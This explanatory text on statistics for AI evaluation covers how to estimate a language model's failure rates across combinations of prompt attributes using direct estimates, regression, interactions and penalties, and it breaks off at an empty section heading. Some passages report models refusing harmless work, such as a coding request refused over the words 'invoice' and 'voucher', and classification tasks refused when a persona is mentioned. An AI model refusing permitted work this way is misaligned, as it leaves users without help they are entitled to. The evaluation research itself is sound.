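# Estimating how a language model behaves across combinations of prompt attributes from few tests

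## Describing prompts by their attributes

A language model's answer to a written request, or prompt, depends on more than the substance of the request. The same question might get a careful reply in English and a careless one in Hindi, or the model might refuse to answer until the user asks for a numbered list. Evaluators therefore describe prompts by attributes such as language, topic, tone and format, and try to estimate how often a model misbehaves for each combination. Each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations, so six attributes with two to five values each can give close to a thousand, too many to test thoroughly. Evaluators instead use results from related combinations to estimate behaviour in those with few tests, and they need to know when to trust these estimates.

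An *attribute* is a recorded property of a prompt, such as its language or the user's stated role. A *level* is one value an attribute can take, such as French for language. A *cell* is a combination of one level from each attribute. To fill in a table of cells, an evaluator chooses the attributes and levels, obtains prompts, collects the model's answers and grades each answer for the behaviour of interest.

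### Choosing attributes and levels

There is no natural list of prompt attributes. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, studied how a patient's wording changes the diagnoses that models suggest. They altered exam questions in ways that real patients plausibly would, and sorted the changes into content, format and tone because a user can vary each of these independently. They avoided attributes that presuppose another attribute. The confidence of a user's mistaken belief is one example, because a prompt that states no belief has no level of confidence. A table that combined confidence with whether a belief is stated would contain cells that no prompt could fill.

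Researchers also choose the levels of each attribute. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, a 2026 paper with 57 persona attributes, used eighteen stated ages and averaged them in groups of three to get six levels. Coarser levels put more data in each cell, but they blur any sharp change between neighbouring ages in the same group. For *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), three senior diabetes specialists worked in repeated rounds until they agreed on the attributes of a patient case and the cut-offs between levels. Combining the levels gave 480 possible cases. The study used sixteen, favouring cases that doctors see in routine care over artificial edge cases.

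Researchers can also derive attributes from the prompts themselves. For example, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten descriptive sentences about each of 1.4 million user queries in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*.

### Obtaining prompts and grading answers

Writing the prompts by hand or from templates gives the most control. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) combined four styles of pressure on the model, such as personal derogation and conditional approval, with a two-level system factor. Each style was either present or absent, which made 32 versions of every task. Only the added wording changes between versions of a task, so it accounts for a systematic difference in the model's responses.

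Another language model can write prompts with specified attributes. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) includes a template with slots for language, topic, difficulty, style, type of writer, length and a few others, and an instruction to follow them strictly. An evaluator can use this method to produce prompts for almost any combination of attributes with little effort, but the prompts may all share patterns typical of the model that wrote them.

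Prompts from real traffic are realistic, but they may not cover every combination of attributes. Li and colleagues moved on from exam questions to labelling messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. Some attributes were then only labelled, not varied. For example, the researchers could record that a patient gave no test results, but they did not try supplying the results to see what changed. Real data also cover the combinations unevenly. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, studied combinations of patient attributes instead of prompt attributes. Their 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Some combinations may be missing altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release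 by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but had to leave out every conversation with a file attachment, for technical reasons. If "document attached" were an attribute, half of the combinations would have no data.

A grader, usually another model, then judges the answers, and the failure rate always depends on how strict the grading is. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the graders flagged many answers for containing procedural detail, even though the answers discouraged drug use. Anthropic describes this grading as deliberately conservative.

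A rule whose meaning changes from cell to cell distorts comparisons between cells more than a uniformly strict rule does. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four small models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% on average in four lower-resource languages. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the models were safer in those languages, because "not harmful" covers more than refusal. In an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from the same models, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Li and colleagues checked their model graders against clinicians on random samples. An evaluator would have to repeat such a check in each language to catch a problem that varies with language.

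### Cell rates and direct estimates

The *cell rate* is the true probability that the model shows the behaviour on a prompt drawn from a cell. The *direct estimate* is the share of the cell's tested answers that show the behaviour. If two of a cell's five tested answers show it, the direct estimate is 40%, regardless of the results in other cells.

A cell still contains many different prompts. An urgent question about health from a parent, in French, could concern a mild fever or a child who has swallowed bleach, and the model may handle one well and the other badly. The cell rate averages over all of these prompts, so it depends on how the evaluator obtained them. Two evaluators with identical tables may be estimating different rates if one uses templates and the other uses real traffic.

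Unrecorded attributes can also matter. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for behaviour that surface features of a prompt accidentally trigger. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for help with code, citing the risk of unauthorised access to financial data, apparently because the function names contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". Few evaluators would think to record "contains the word invoice" as an attribute. If such words appear equally often in every cell, their effect is included in the cell rates and can't be separated out. If they appear mostly in the English prompts, for example, their effect will look like an effect of English.

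### The 960-cell example

Invented numbers make it possible to compare methods, since the right answer is known. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice, and records six attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Language | English, French, Hindi, Korean |
| Topic | health, law, money, schoolwork, computing |
| Tone | neutral, friendly, urgent |
| List requested | no, yes |
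| User's stated role | none, student, parent, professional |
| Document attached | no, yes |

This makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 960 cells. The cell rate is 1% in 959 of them and 40% in the remaining one (French, health, urgent, list requested, parent, document attached). The evaluator collects five answers from each cell, each to a different prompt, for a total of 4,800.

The exceptional cell barely registers in the total. With equal weight on every cell, the average failure rate is

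(959 × 1% + 1 × 40%) / 960 = 1.04%,

compared with 1.00% if the model had no such weakness. In terms of counts, the evaluator should expect 50 failures in place of 48. Chance alone moves that count by about seven either way from one test to the next, so the two extra failures would not stand out.

### Four questions about one table

An evaluator may want to know the average rate in use, the rate in every cell, the effect of one attribute, or whether the rate in any cell exceeds a limit. A test can settle one of these questions and leave the others open, though people often treat them all as one question ("how safe is the model?").

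The average rate in use is the probability of failure on the prompts that people actually send. It depends on the deployment weights, the share of real use that falls in each cell. If 5% of use fell in the exceptional cell, with the rest spread over the others, the average would be 2.95%. An evaluator with access to real traffic does not need the table. Williams and colleagues took openings of recorded conversations at random, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies as a forecast.

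That forecast may not show where the failures are. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared unsafe response rates across types of harm. Gemini-3-flash's rate was 28.2 percentage points below its overall rate for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. Another model, Muse Spark 1.2, had a low overall rate but was still disproportionately weak on psychological harm. Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, but its headline figure is a single rate of harmless responses, which was 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from one area, illegal substances. Knowing this is more useful to a developer who wants to fix the problem than knowing the overall rates. Someone who wants the rate for every combination of area and language needs 112 numbers, and the invented example would require 960.

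Estimating the effect of one attribute takes far less data per cell, because the evaluator can pool the cells. In the 960-cell example, the comparison uses all 4,800 answers, 2,400 with a document attached and 2,400 without. Pooling can work even with one test per cell, as in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness. It has 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, one pair for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. The score rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could trace the gain to two types of task, humorous stories that argue a position and attempts to persuade the user. A single pair per cell provides very little evidence about persuasion on any one topic.

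Whether any cell exceeds a limit depends only on the worst cell. If the limit is 5%, the chatbot in the example fails despite its 959 good cells. An average is nearly useless for answering this question, and so is a list of attribute effects, for a reason that takes a little arithmetic to explain.

### Main effects and interactions

The *main effect* of an attribute is the change in the behaviour associated with it, averaged over the other attributes. An *interaction* is the part of a cell's behaviour that the separate effects of its attributes do not account for. Take two attributes only, with these invented failure rates:

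| | No list requested | List requested |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 4% | 6% |
| Document attached | 8% | 18% |

Attaching a document raises the failure rate by 4 points when the user doesn't request a list (from 4% to 8%) and by 12 points when the user requests one (from 6% to 18%). The main effect of the document is the average of the two, 8 points. The main effect of the list, calculated the same way, is 6 points. Adding half of each main effect to the overall average of 9% gives a predicted rate of 9 + 4 + 3 = 16% for a prompt with both features. The actual rate is 18%, and the 2-point difference is the interaction in that cell.

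Without an interaction, the document would add the same amount in both columns. Real models often show interactions. When Li and colleagues hid the answer options from GPT-4.1-mini, its accuracy fell by 22.2% on one set of medical exam questions and by 3.9% on a harder set. The effect of hiding the options depends on the questions, so the average of the two drops describes neither set well.

In the 960-cell example, almost all of the problem comes from an interaction between attributes. The average rate is 1.08% over the 480 cells with a document and 1.00% over those without one. This main effect of 0.08 points is well below the roughly 0.3 points by which chance moves the measured difference. The other five attributes also appear to have little effect on their own. French, urgency and parents are dangerous only in this one combination.

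### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Any method for estimating a cell rate can go wrong in two ways. Imagine that the evaluator repeats the whole test many times with fresh prompts. *Bias* is the distance between the method's average result over those repetitions and the true rate. *Variance* measures how much the results scatter around their own average. The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth, and it combines the two:

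mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Herlihy and colleagues use this decomposition into bias and variance to explain the weakness of direct estimates. A direct estimate has no bias, so all of its error is variance. For a cell with rate *p* and *n* answers, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so halving it takes twice as many answers.

With five answers, the direct estimate for an ordinary cell in the example can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. It is never 1%. Usually it is 0%, and about one time in twenty it is 20% or more, which averages out correctly but is wrong every single time. The crudest alternative is to ignore the cell's own results and give every cell the share of failures in all 4,800 answers, about 1.04%. That number hardly varies from one test to the next, so nearly all of its error is bias in the cells that differ from the average. The mean squared errors, in squared percentage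 points, come out as follows:

| Method | Ordinary cell (true rate 1%) | Exceptional cell (true rate 40%) | Average over all 960 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 19.8 | 480 | 20.3 |
| Overall share of failures | 0.02 | 1,518 | 1.6 |

The crude method is more than twelve times better than the direct estimate by average error over the table, but it is off by 39 points in the one cell where the model is dangerous. The direct estimate does better in that cell, though its typical error there is still about 22 points.

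## Why every combination cannot be tested on its own

An evaluator can reduce such large errors in a small table by collecting more answers in every cell until each direct estimate is good enough by itself. In a large table, the evaluator runs out of money or prompts, because each added attribute multiplies the number of cells, and each cell needs hundreds of answers before an absence of failures is good evidence that failures are rare.

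### How the number of cells grows

If an evaluator records *k* attributes, and the first has *L*₁ levels, the second *L*₂ and so on, then

number of cells = *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₖ.

Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) multiplies in the same way to count the ways of distorting a test image. Blur, contrast and scale, each at six levels of severity, make 216 combinations, or 916 if the order of the distortions matters.

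The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s to describe how rapidly computation grows in dynamic programming, a method of optimising decisions in stages, as a problem gains variables. An evaluator faces a similar problem because each added attribute spreads a fixed number of answers over more cells. If the evaluator in the 960-cell example adds two attributes with five levels each, such as the user's country and the length of the conversation, the table grows to 24,000 cells. The 4,800 answers that used to provide five per cell now leave at least 19,200 cells empty. Only the combinations run short of data, since each of the five topics still has about 960 answers.

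### What a clean result shows

Suppose a cell has rate *p* and the evaluator collects *n* independent answers, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances for the next. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With five answers the bound is 45%, so a cell where the model fails at that rate would still pass a five-answer test about once in twenty tries. The exceptional cell, with a 40% failure rate, would pass 7.8% of the time.

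*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small medical trials, where doctors may see no side effects because they treated few patients. The paper also uses the bound to choose how many patients a trial needs. For example, up to 31% of patients on a certain cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

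An evaluator can also set a limit *p* on the failure rate and solve for *n*, the number of clean answers needed. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is 298.1 for a limit of 1%, so the cell needs 299 clean answers. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, works well above about 30 answers, but for five it gives 60% instead of 45%.

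| Limit on the cell rate | Clean answers per cell | Total for 960 cells | Total for 24,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 56,640 | 1,416,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 287,040 | 7,176,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,875,200 | 71,880,000 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight widely used test suites with this standard. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%, but only on a single rate for the whole suite. The largest had 2,100 prompts, enough to reach that limit separately in seven cells.

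Whether 287,040 answers is too many depends on the budget. If generating and grading each answer costs one cent, the total is about $2,900, which a large developer can easily pay. The 7.2 million answers for the larger table would cost about $72,000, and two more five-level attributes would raise the cost to $1.8 million. A developer may run out of prompts before it runs out of money, because each cell needs 299 different ones. It is hard, for example, to think of 299 different urgent health questions from French-speaking parents who attach a document and want a list.

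The totals in the table are also minimums, because they assume that no answer fails. A cell with a true failure rate of exactly 1% produces 299 answers without a failure only 5% of the time, so the evaluator can't expect to show that the ordinary cells in the example are below 1%. A limit of 5% is more realistic, but an ordinary cell still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 answers. If the evaluator allows one failure per cell, each cell needs 93 answers instead of 59.

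Each bound also has its own 5% risk of error. If all 960 cells had a rate of 1%, about 48 of them would produce 299 clean answers, and the evaluator would wrongly declare them below the limit. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same need to correct for multiplicity when people monitor many rare events at once. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of cells. To be 95% confident about all 960 cells together, the evaluator then needs 982 clean answers from each, or 942,720 in total.

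### False alarms

With so few answers per cell, harmless cells can also look dangerous. Each ordinary cell has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of showing at least one failure in five answers, so about 47 of the 959 will have a direct estimate of 20% or more, at least twenty times their true rate of 1%. An evaluator who lists every cell with a failure will list about 48, of which at most one is worse than the rest.

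Ranking the cells by their direct estimates helps somewhat, but only at the very top. The exceptional cell has two or more failures 66% of the time, while on average only about one ordinary cell does. But 26% of the time the exceptional cell has a single failure and ties with about 46 ordinary cells, and otherwise it has none and the ranking misses it. A failure rate of 40% is also unusually easy to detect. If the cell's rate were 10%, still ten times the normal rate, it would have two or more failures only 8% of the time.

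Chance alone determines the order of the other 959 cells in the ranking, since their failure rates are identical. If the evaluator repeated the whole test with fresh prompts, about 47 of these cells would again show failures, but only two or three would show them in both tests. Comparing two versions of a chatbot cell by cell is just as unreliable. Even if nothing had changed, about 45 cells would seem to have got worse and about 45 to have improved. The evaluator has little reason to start fixing any of the suspicious cells without retesting them.

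### Repeated answers to one prompt

An evaluator who can't find 299 different prompts for a cell might write 60 and collect five answers to each. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the five answers will differ, but the evaluator learns less from them than from answers to five different prompts. More answers to a prompt about a child with a mild fever give a better idea of how the model handles mild fevers, but not of how it handles a child who has swallowed bleach.

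This can be put in terms of variance. When each of *k* prompts gets *m* answers, the variance of the estimated cell rate is

(variance between prompts) / *k* + (variance within prompts) / (*k* × *m*).

Raising *m* shrinks only the second term, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out for its own safety tests with eight answers per prompt. The evaluator needs more prompts to shrink the first term.

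The loss depends on *r*, the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference to the chance of failure, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. Let each answer have variance *v*. The average of *m* answers to one prompt then has variance

(*m* × *v* + *m*(*m* − 1) × *r* × *v*) / *m*² = (*v* / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If the *m* answers to a prompt were independent, the variance of their average would be *v*/*m*, where *v* is the variance of a single answer. A correlation of *r* between the answers multiplies this by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, which is called the *design effect*. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) traces the term to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With five answers per prompt and a correlation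 of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the five answers count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the 300 answers to 60 prompts count as 100.

If answers to the same prompt have correlation *r*, the effective sample size per prompt can't exceed 1/*r*, however many answers the evaluator collects. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of two prompts. The same limit applies when a grader judges the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

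A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran each question 64 times and found correlations from 0.30, for GPT-4o on one level of a general assistant benchmark, to 0.74, for GPT-4o with web search on a set of factual questions. GPT-5 with web search scored 0.50 on the factual set. Even a lower correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when there are many answers per prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models name individual people, collected 20 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers therefore gave only as much information as 407 independent answers.

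Different prompts can also be too similar, especially if they come from the same template. Qiu measured this with school maths problems in which only details such as names and numbers vary within a template. Across draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. Among programming tasks from the same code repository it was only about 0.04, so an evaluator has to measure the correlation rather than assume it is high.

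Ignoring the correlation can suggest an interaction that the data don't support. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender. When they averaged the errors for each speaker before the analysis, that evidence disappeared, although race and gender still had separate effects. An interaction may exist, but 105 speakers were too few to establish it.

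Published results don't always include enough detail for a correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts the grader judged at least one of the answers more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but a user receives one answer, so the rate per answer matters more. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

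Kaur also warns against inserting the effective sample size into the exact bound, because the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. Five answers to one prompt with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective sample size of 1.7, which would give an upper bound of 83%. That figure is only a rough indication of how little the evaluator has learned. Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which each prompt has its own failure rate.

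### Dropping or merging small cells

Evaluators who can't collect more data often reduce the number of groups, because some groups are too small to give precise estimates. In the diabetes data of Herlihy and colleagues, the 5,000 patients fall into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Eight groups have fewer than ten members, and nearly half have fewer than 25. Even if a model made no mistakes on the six Hispanic women over 80, the upper bound on its error rate for them would be 39%.

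One option is to drop the small groups, which avoids publishing numbers that are mostly noise. Requiring at least ten patients per group would remove a quarter of the groups but at most 72 patients, or 1.4% of the data, so the overall average would hardly change and readers might not notice the gap. But a group that is small in the test data may not be small in use, and its size is no evidence that the model treats its members well.

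The other option is to merge cells. In the 960-cell example, the evaluator could ignore tone, then also whether the user requested a list, then also the user's role:

| Attributes ignored | Cells left | Answers per cell | Upper bound if none fails | True rate of the cell that contains the exceptional one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 960 | 5 | 45% | 40% |
| tone | 320 | 15 | 18% | 14% |
| tone, list | 160 | 30 | 9.5% | 7.5% |
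| tone, list, role | 40 | 120 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Merging cells makes each estimate more precise, but the estimate is then an average over the merged cells. With three attributes ignored, the merged cell has a failure rate of 2.6%, below a limit of 5%, even though the model fails 40% of the time on one kind of request inside it. Collecting more data for the merged cell would not reveal this problem, because the average would stay near 2.6%.

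Merging cells does little harm if they have similar rates, and an evaluator may have good reason to think that tone hardly matters. A catch-all category such as "other", which Herlihy and colleagues say is commonly used for small groups, is harder to justify because the groups in it may have nothing in common except being small. Its rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If the next test includes more prompts from a cell with a high rate, the rate for "other" will rise even though the model hasn't changed. Herlihy and colleagues wanted to keep even the smallest groups separate, so they developed a regression method that uses data from related groups to estimate each one.

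## Regression on attributes and their interactions

A regression uses all the answers to estimate a small number of effects, then calculates every cell's rate from those effects. The evaluator in the 960-cell example has only five answers to urgent health questions from French-speaking parents who attach a document and want a list, but has 1,200 answers to questions in French, 960 to questions about health and 1,600 to urgent questions. If a cell's rate follows from the separate effects of its attributes, these larger samples are enough to predict it. The regression also predicts rates for cells with no answers.

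### The additive model

A regression takes numbers as input, so the evaluator first codes each attribute's levels as numbers. One level of each attribute is the *reference level*, and every other level gets a variable that is 1 if the prompt has that level and 0 if it doesn't. With English as the reference level, language is coded as three variables, one each for French, Hindi and Korean. An English prompt has 0 in all three, so English doesn't need its own variable.

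Since each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the usual choice is *logistic regression*, which works with the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) instead of the rate *p*. A rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The additive model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a sum:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β(French) + β(health) + β(urgent) + …

The sum has one coefficient for each non-reference level in the prompt, and β₀ is the log-odds in the cell where every attribute is at its reference level. Software searches for the coefficients that make the observed failures and successes most probable. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a coefficient of 1.1 about triples them.

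Suppose the reference cell fails 1% of the time, and that attaching a document triples the odds of failure, as does requesting a list. Either feature alone raises the odds from 1/99 to 3/99, a failure rate of 2.9%. Both together raise them to 9/99, a rate of 8.3%. The evaluator can calculate the 8.3% without testing any prompt that has both features, but it will be right only if attaching a document multiplies the odds by the same factor with and without a list.

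### Adding interactions

To drop that assumption, the evaluator adds a variable that is 1 only when the prompt has both a document and a request for a list. When attributes have more levels, each pair of non-reference levels needs its own variable, so language, with 3 non-reference levels, and topic, with 4, need 3 × 4 = 12. A three-way interaction works the same way and allows, for example, the extra effect of combining a document with a request for a list to be larger in Hindi than in English.

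In the 960-cell example, the additive model has an intercept and 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 14 other coefficients. The fifteen pairs of attributes add 78 more, and the twenty triples add 220. With all interactions up to six-way, the model has 960 coefficients, one per cell, and the regression returns the direct estimates.

| Regression | Coefficients for 960 cells | Coefficients for 24,000 cells | Average mean squared error, 960 cells |
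|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 15 | 23 | 1.9 |
| With pairs | 93 | 229 | 3.4 |
| With pairs and triples | 313 | 1,297 | 7.7 |
| Full | 960 | 24,000 | 20.3 |

The third column is for the larger table, which has two more five-level attributes. The additive model needs only a few more coefficients for this table, so it remains usable when most cells are empty.

The last column gives errors, in squared percentage points, for a least-squares regression on the failure percentages, for which they are easy to calculate. With five answers in every cell, a regression with *k* coefficients has on average *k*/960 of the variance of the direct estimates. Its average squared bias is 1.58 × (1 − *k*/960), all from the exceptional cell. Adding the pairs therefore reduces the squared bias from 1.56 to 1.43 but raises the variance from 0.3 to 2.0. Even the additive model does slightly worse than giving every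 cell the overall share of failures, which had an error of 1.6, because no attribute in this example has much effect on its own. The regression still estimates the exceptional cell poorly when triples are included, putting it at about 14% on average. In a table with strong two-way interactions, adding the pairs could easily reduce the squared bias by more than it raises the variance.

Interactions also change what the other coefficients mean. With reference levels, the coefficient for a document is its effect when the user doesn't request a list, and no longer an average over both cases. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compared the average length of answers, in words:

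| | English answer | Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

The paper reports a main effect of −224.3 words for Norwegian answers, but this is the difference for English prompts only. Averaged over both prompt languages, Norwegian answers are about 74 words shorter. The choice of how to code the levels changes what the coefficients mean but not the four predicted lengths.

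### Interactions depend on the scale

When a document and a list each triple the odds, there is no interaction on the log-odds scale, but there is one in percentage points. Each feature alone raises the rate by 1.9 points from a baseline of 1%, so adding the two effects predicts 4.9%. The actual rate is 8.3%, and the remaining 3.5 points count as an interaction. Both descriptions are correct, but percentage points are more useful for working out how many extra users will receive unsafe advice. Log-odds are often better for predicting cells, partly because the predictions always stay between 0% and 100%.

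Some evidence also suggests that language models combine influences roughly additively on the log-odds scale. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) fitted additive models to the log-odds of answers to two-choice questions. The additive models typically explained about 75% of the variation among new prompts, though the share ranged from roughly 30% to 99%.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured interactions in percentage points. They gave 164 programming problems to five OpenAI models under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency. For each prompt that combined all three kinds of constraint, they predicted the score by adding the separate effects to the score for the bare prompt. The largest gap between predicted and actual scores was for GPT-4o-mini answering in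 JSON (a structured data format) as an expert with moderate urgency. It was predicted to solve 85.4% of the problems and solved 73.2%. The two GPT-4.1 models scored higher than predicted, by less than two points on average.

GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same with the combination as with the bare prompt (73.8%), so the gap of 12.2 points doesn't mean that the combination made it much worse than usual. JSON alone had raised the score to 79.3%, but the gains from separate constraints didn't add up. Calculating the prediction on the log-odds scale would still give about 85%, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap. The bare prompt's score is more suspect, because the prediction equals the sum of the three single-constraint scores minus twice that score. If GPT-4o-mini had solved five more problems with the bare prompt, all eight predictions would have been six points lower, and the average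 gap of 7.6 points would have mostly disappeared. Jadhav and colleagues tested differences between pairs of conditions for significance, but not the interactions.

Adding effects in percentage points failed for the reasoning model o3-mini. It solved 59.8% of the problems with the bare prompt, and the separate effects were 20 to 30 points each, so adding them to that score would predict well over 100%. The researchers left this model out of the interaction analysis.

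Some interactions exist on every scale. Norwegian answers are shorter than English ones when the prompt is in English, and longer when the prompt is in Norwegian. A logarithm, or any other transformation that preserves order, can't change which of two lengths is larger, so the effect of the answer's language still reverses.

### Combinations without failures

When failures are rare, a level of an attribute may have none in the data, and logistic regression then has no finite best value for that level's coefficient. The best-fitting failure rate is 0%, and the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity, so lowering the coefficient always fits the data slightly better. The software stops at a large negative number that depends on its settings, and usually reports a very large standard error.

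In the 960-cell example, the additive model is very unlikely to have a level with no failures, because every level has at least 960 answers. But each combination of language and topic has only 240 answers, so it has a 9% chance of having no failures. On average, nearly two of the 20 combinations will have none, and even one makes the regression with pairs break down. With triples, more than half of the 80 combinations of language, topic and role would have no failures.

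The usual remedy is a *penalty* on large coefficients. A *lasso* penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and a *ridge* penalty uses their squares instead. The evaluator chooses λ. Suppose a level has *n* answers with no failures, all with the same fitted failure rate *p*. Lowering the coefficient slightly then improves the fit in proportion to *n* × *p* but raises the lasso penalty in proportion to λ, so the coefficient stops falling when *n* × *p* = λ. With *n* = 240 and λ = 1, the fitted rate stops at 0.42% instead of falling to zero.

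A light penalty may not help much. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied how often 16 models refuse harmless classification tasks when the prompt mentions a persona, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. They tested a random sample of the combinations of persona, task, phrasing and model. Their penalised logistic regression suggests that the choice of model matters most, followed by the task, and that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. But Qwen2.5-32B, which never refused, has a coefficient of −19.34 relative to Llama2-13B, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by about four billionths. Since Llama2-13B refused 87% of requests to rate offensive text, the coefficient implies that Qwen2.5-32B would refuse about three in 100 million. Its 47,010 answers, none of them refusals, could at best show that the rate is below about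 one in 16,000.

### A regression that can return to the direct estimates

The additive model has little variance but can't represent an unusual cell, while the full regression can represent any table but is as noisy as the direct estimates. Herlihy and colleagues combine the two with a lasso penalty. Their *structured regression* takes the direct estimates as its data, so it also works for measures that are not simple rates, such as the word error rate of a speech recogniser. For each cell *a*, let *Z*ₐ be the direct estimate, σₐ² its variance, and φₐ a list of variables that describe the cell. The method finds the intercept θ₀ and coefficients θ that minimise

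Σₐ (1/σₐ²) × (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − *Z*ₐ)² + λ × Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the direct estimates. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to cells with more data, so a cell with six patients counts less than one with several hundred. The second sum is the penalty, which leaves out the intercept.

In the diabetes data, which has 32 cells by race, age and gender, φₐ includes one variable for each of the ten attribute levels, with no reference level left out, and another 32 that each identify a single cell. The researchers also added seven averages for each cell, such as the average number of inpatient visits in the previous year. For prompts, a comparable variable might be the average prompt length in each cell.

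When λ is zero, the cell variables allow the regression to match every direct estimate exactly. When λ is very large, all the coefficients are zero, and every cell gets the same average of the direct estimates, weighted by 1/σₐ². In between, the penalty favours coefficients that apply to many cells at once. Suppose that all 240 French cells in the 960-cell example had a failure rate two points higher than the rest. Representing this with cell variables would take 240 coefficients of 2, which would add 480λ to the penalty, but a single coefficient of 2 for French does the same and adds only 2λ. A cell variable gets a nonzero coefficient only if the cell's own data differ enough from the prediction based on its levels.

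The variances must also be estimated from the data. A small cell gives a poor estimate of its own variance. For example, five answers without a failure would give an estimated variance of zero, and so an infinite weight. Herlihy and colleagues therefore assume that σₐ² = σ²/*n*ₐ, where *n*ₐ is the number of data points in the cell and σ² is the same for all cells. They estimate σ² by *bootstrapping* (resampling the data within each cell many times) and then averaging the results with more weight on large cells. In the 960-cell example, the assumption of a common σ² would be badly wrong for the exceptional cell, whose direct estimate has 24 times the variance of that of an ordinary cell. Wrong weights make the estimates less precise, but the estimates still approach the true rates as the data grow.

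The researchers choose λ by *cross-validation*. They divide the data into ten parts, spreading each cell as evenly as possible across them. For each candidate λ, they fit the regression to nine parts and compare its predictions with the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the tenth once. They then use the λ with the smallest error. In the 960-cell example, this choice would depend almost entirely on the 959 ordinary cells.

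The penalty introduces some bias, so a confidence interval calculated from the variance alone would be too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues use a procedure that Liu, Xu and Li published in 2020. A lasso first selects variables, and a second regression then applies a ridge penalty only to those that the lasso left out. The procedure then runs a *residual bootstrap*. The residuals are the differences between the direct estimates and the fitted values. The bootstrap creates many artificial tables by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values, and repeats the whole fit on each one. The spread of the results determines the interval.

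### The diabetes experiment

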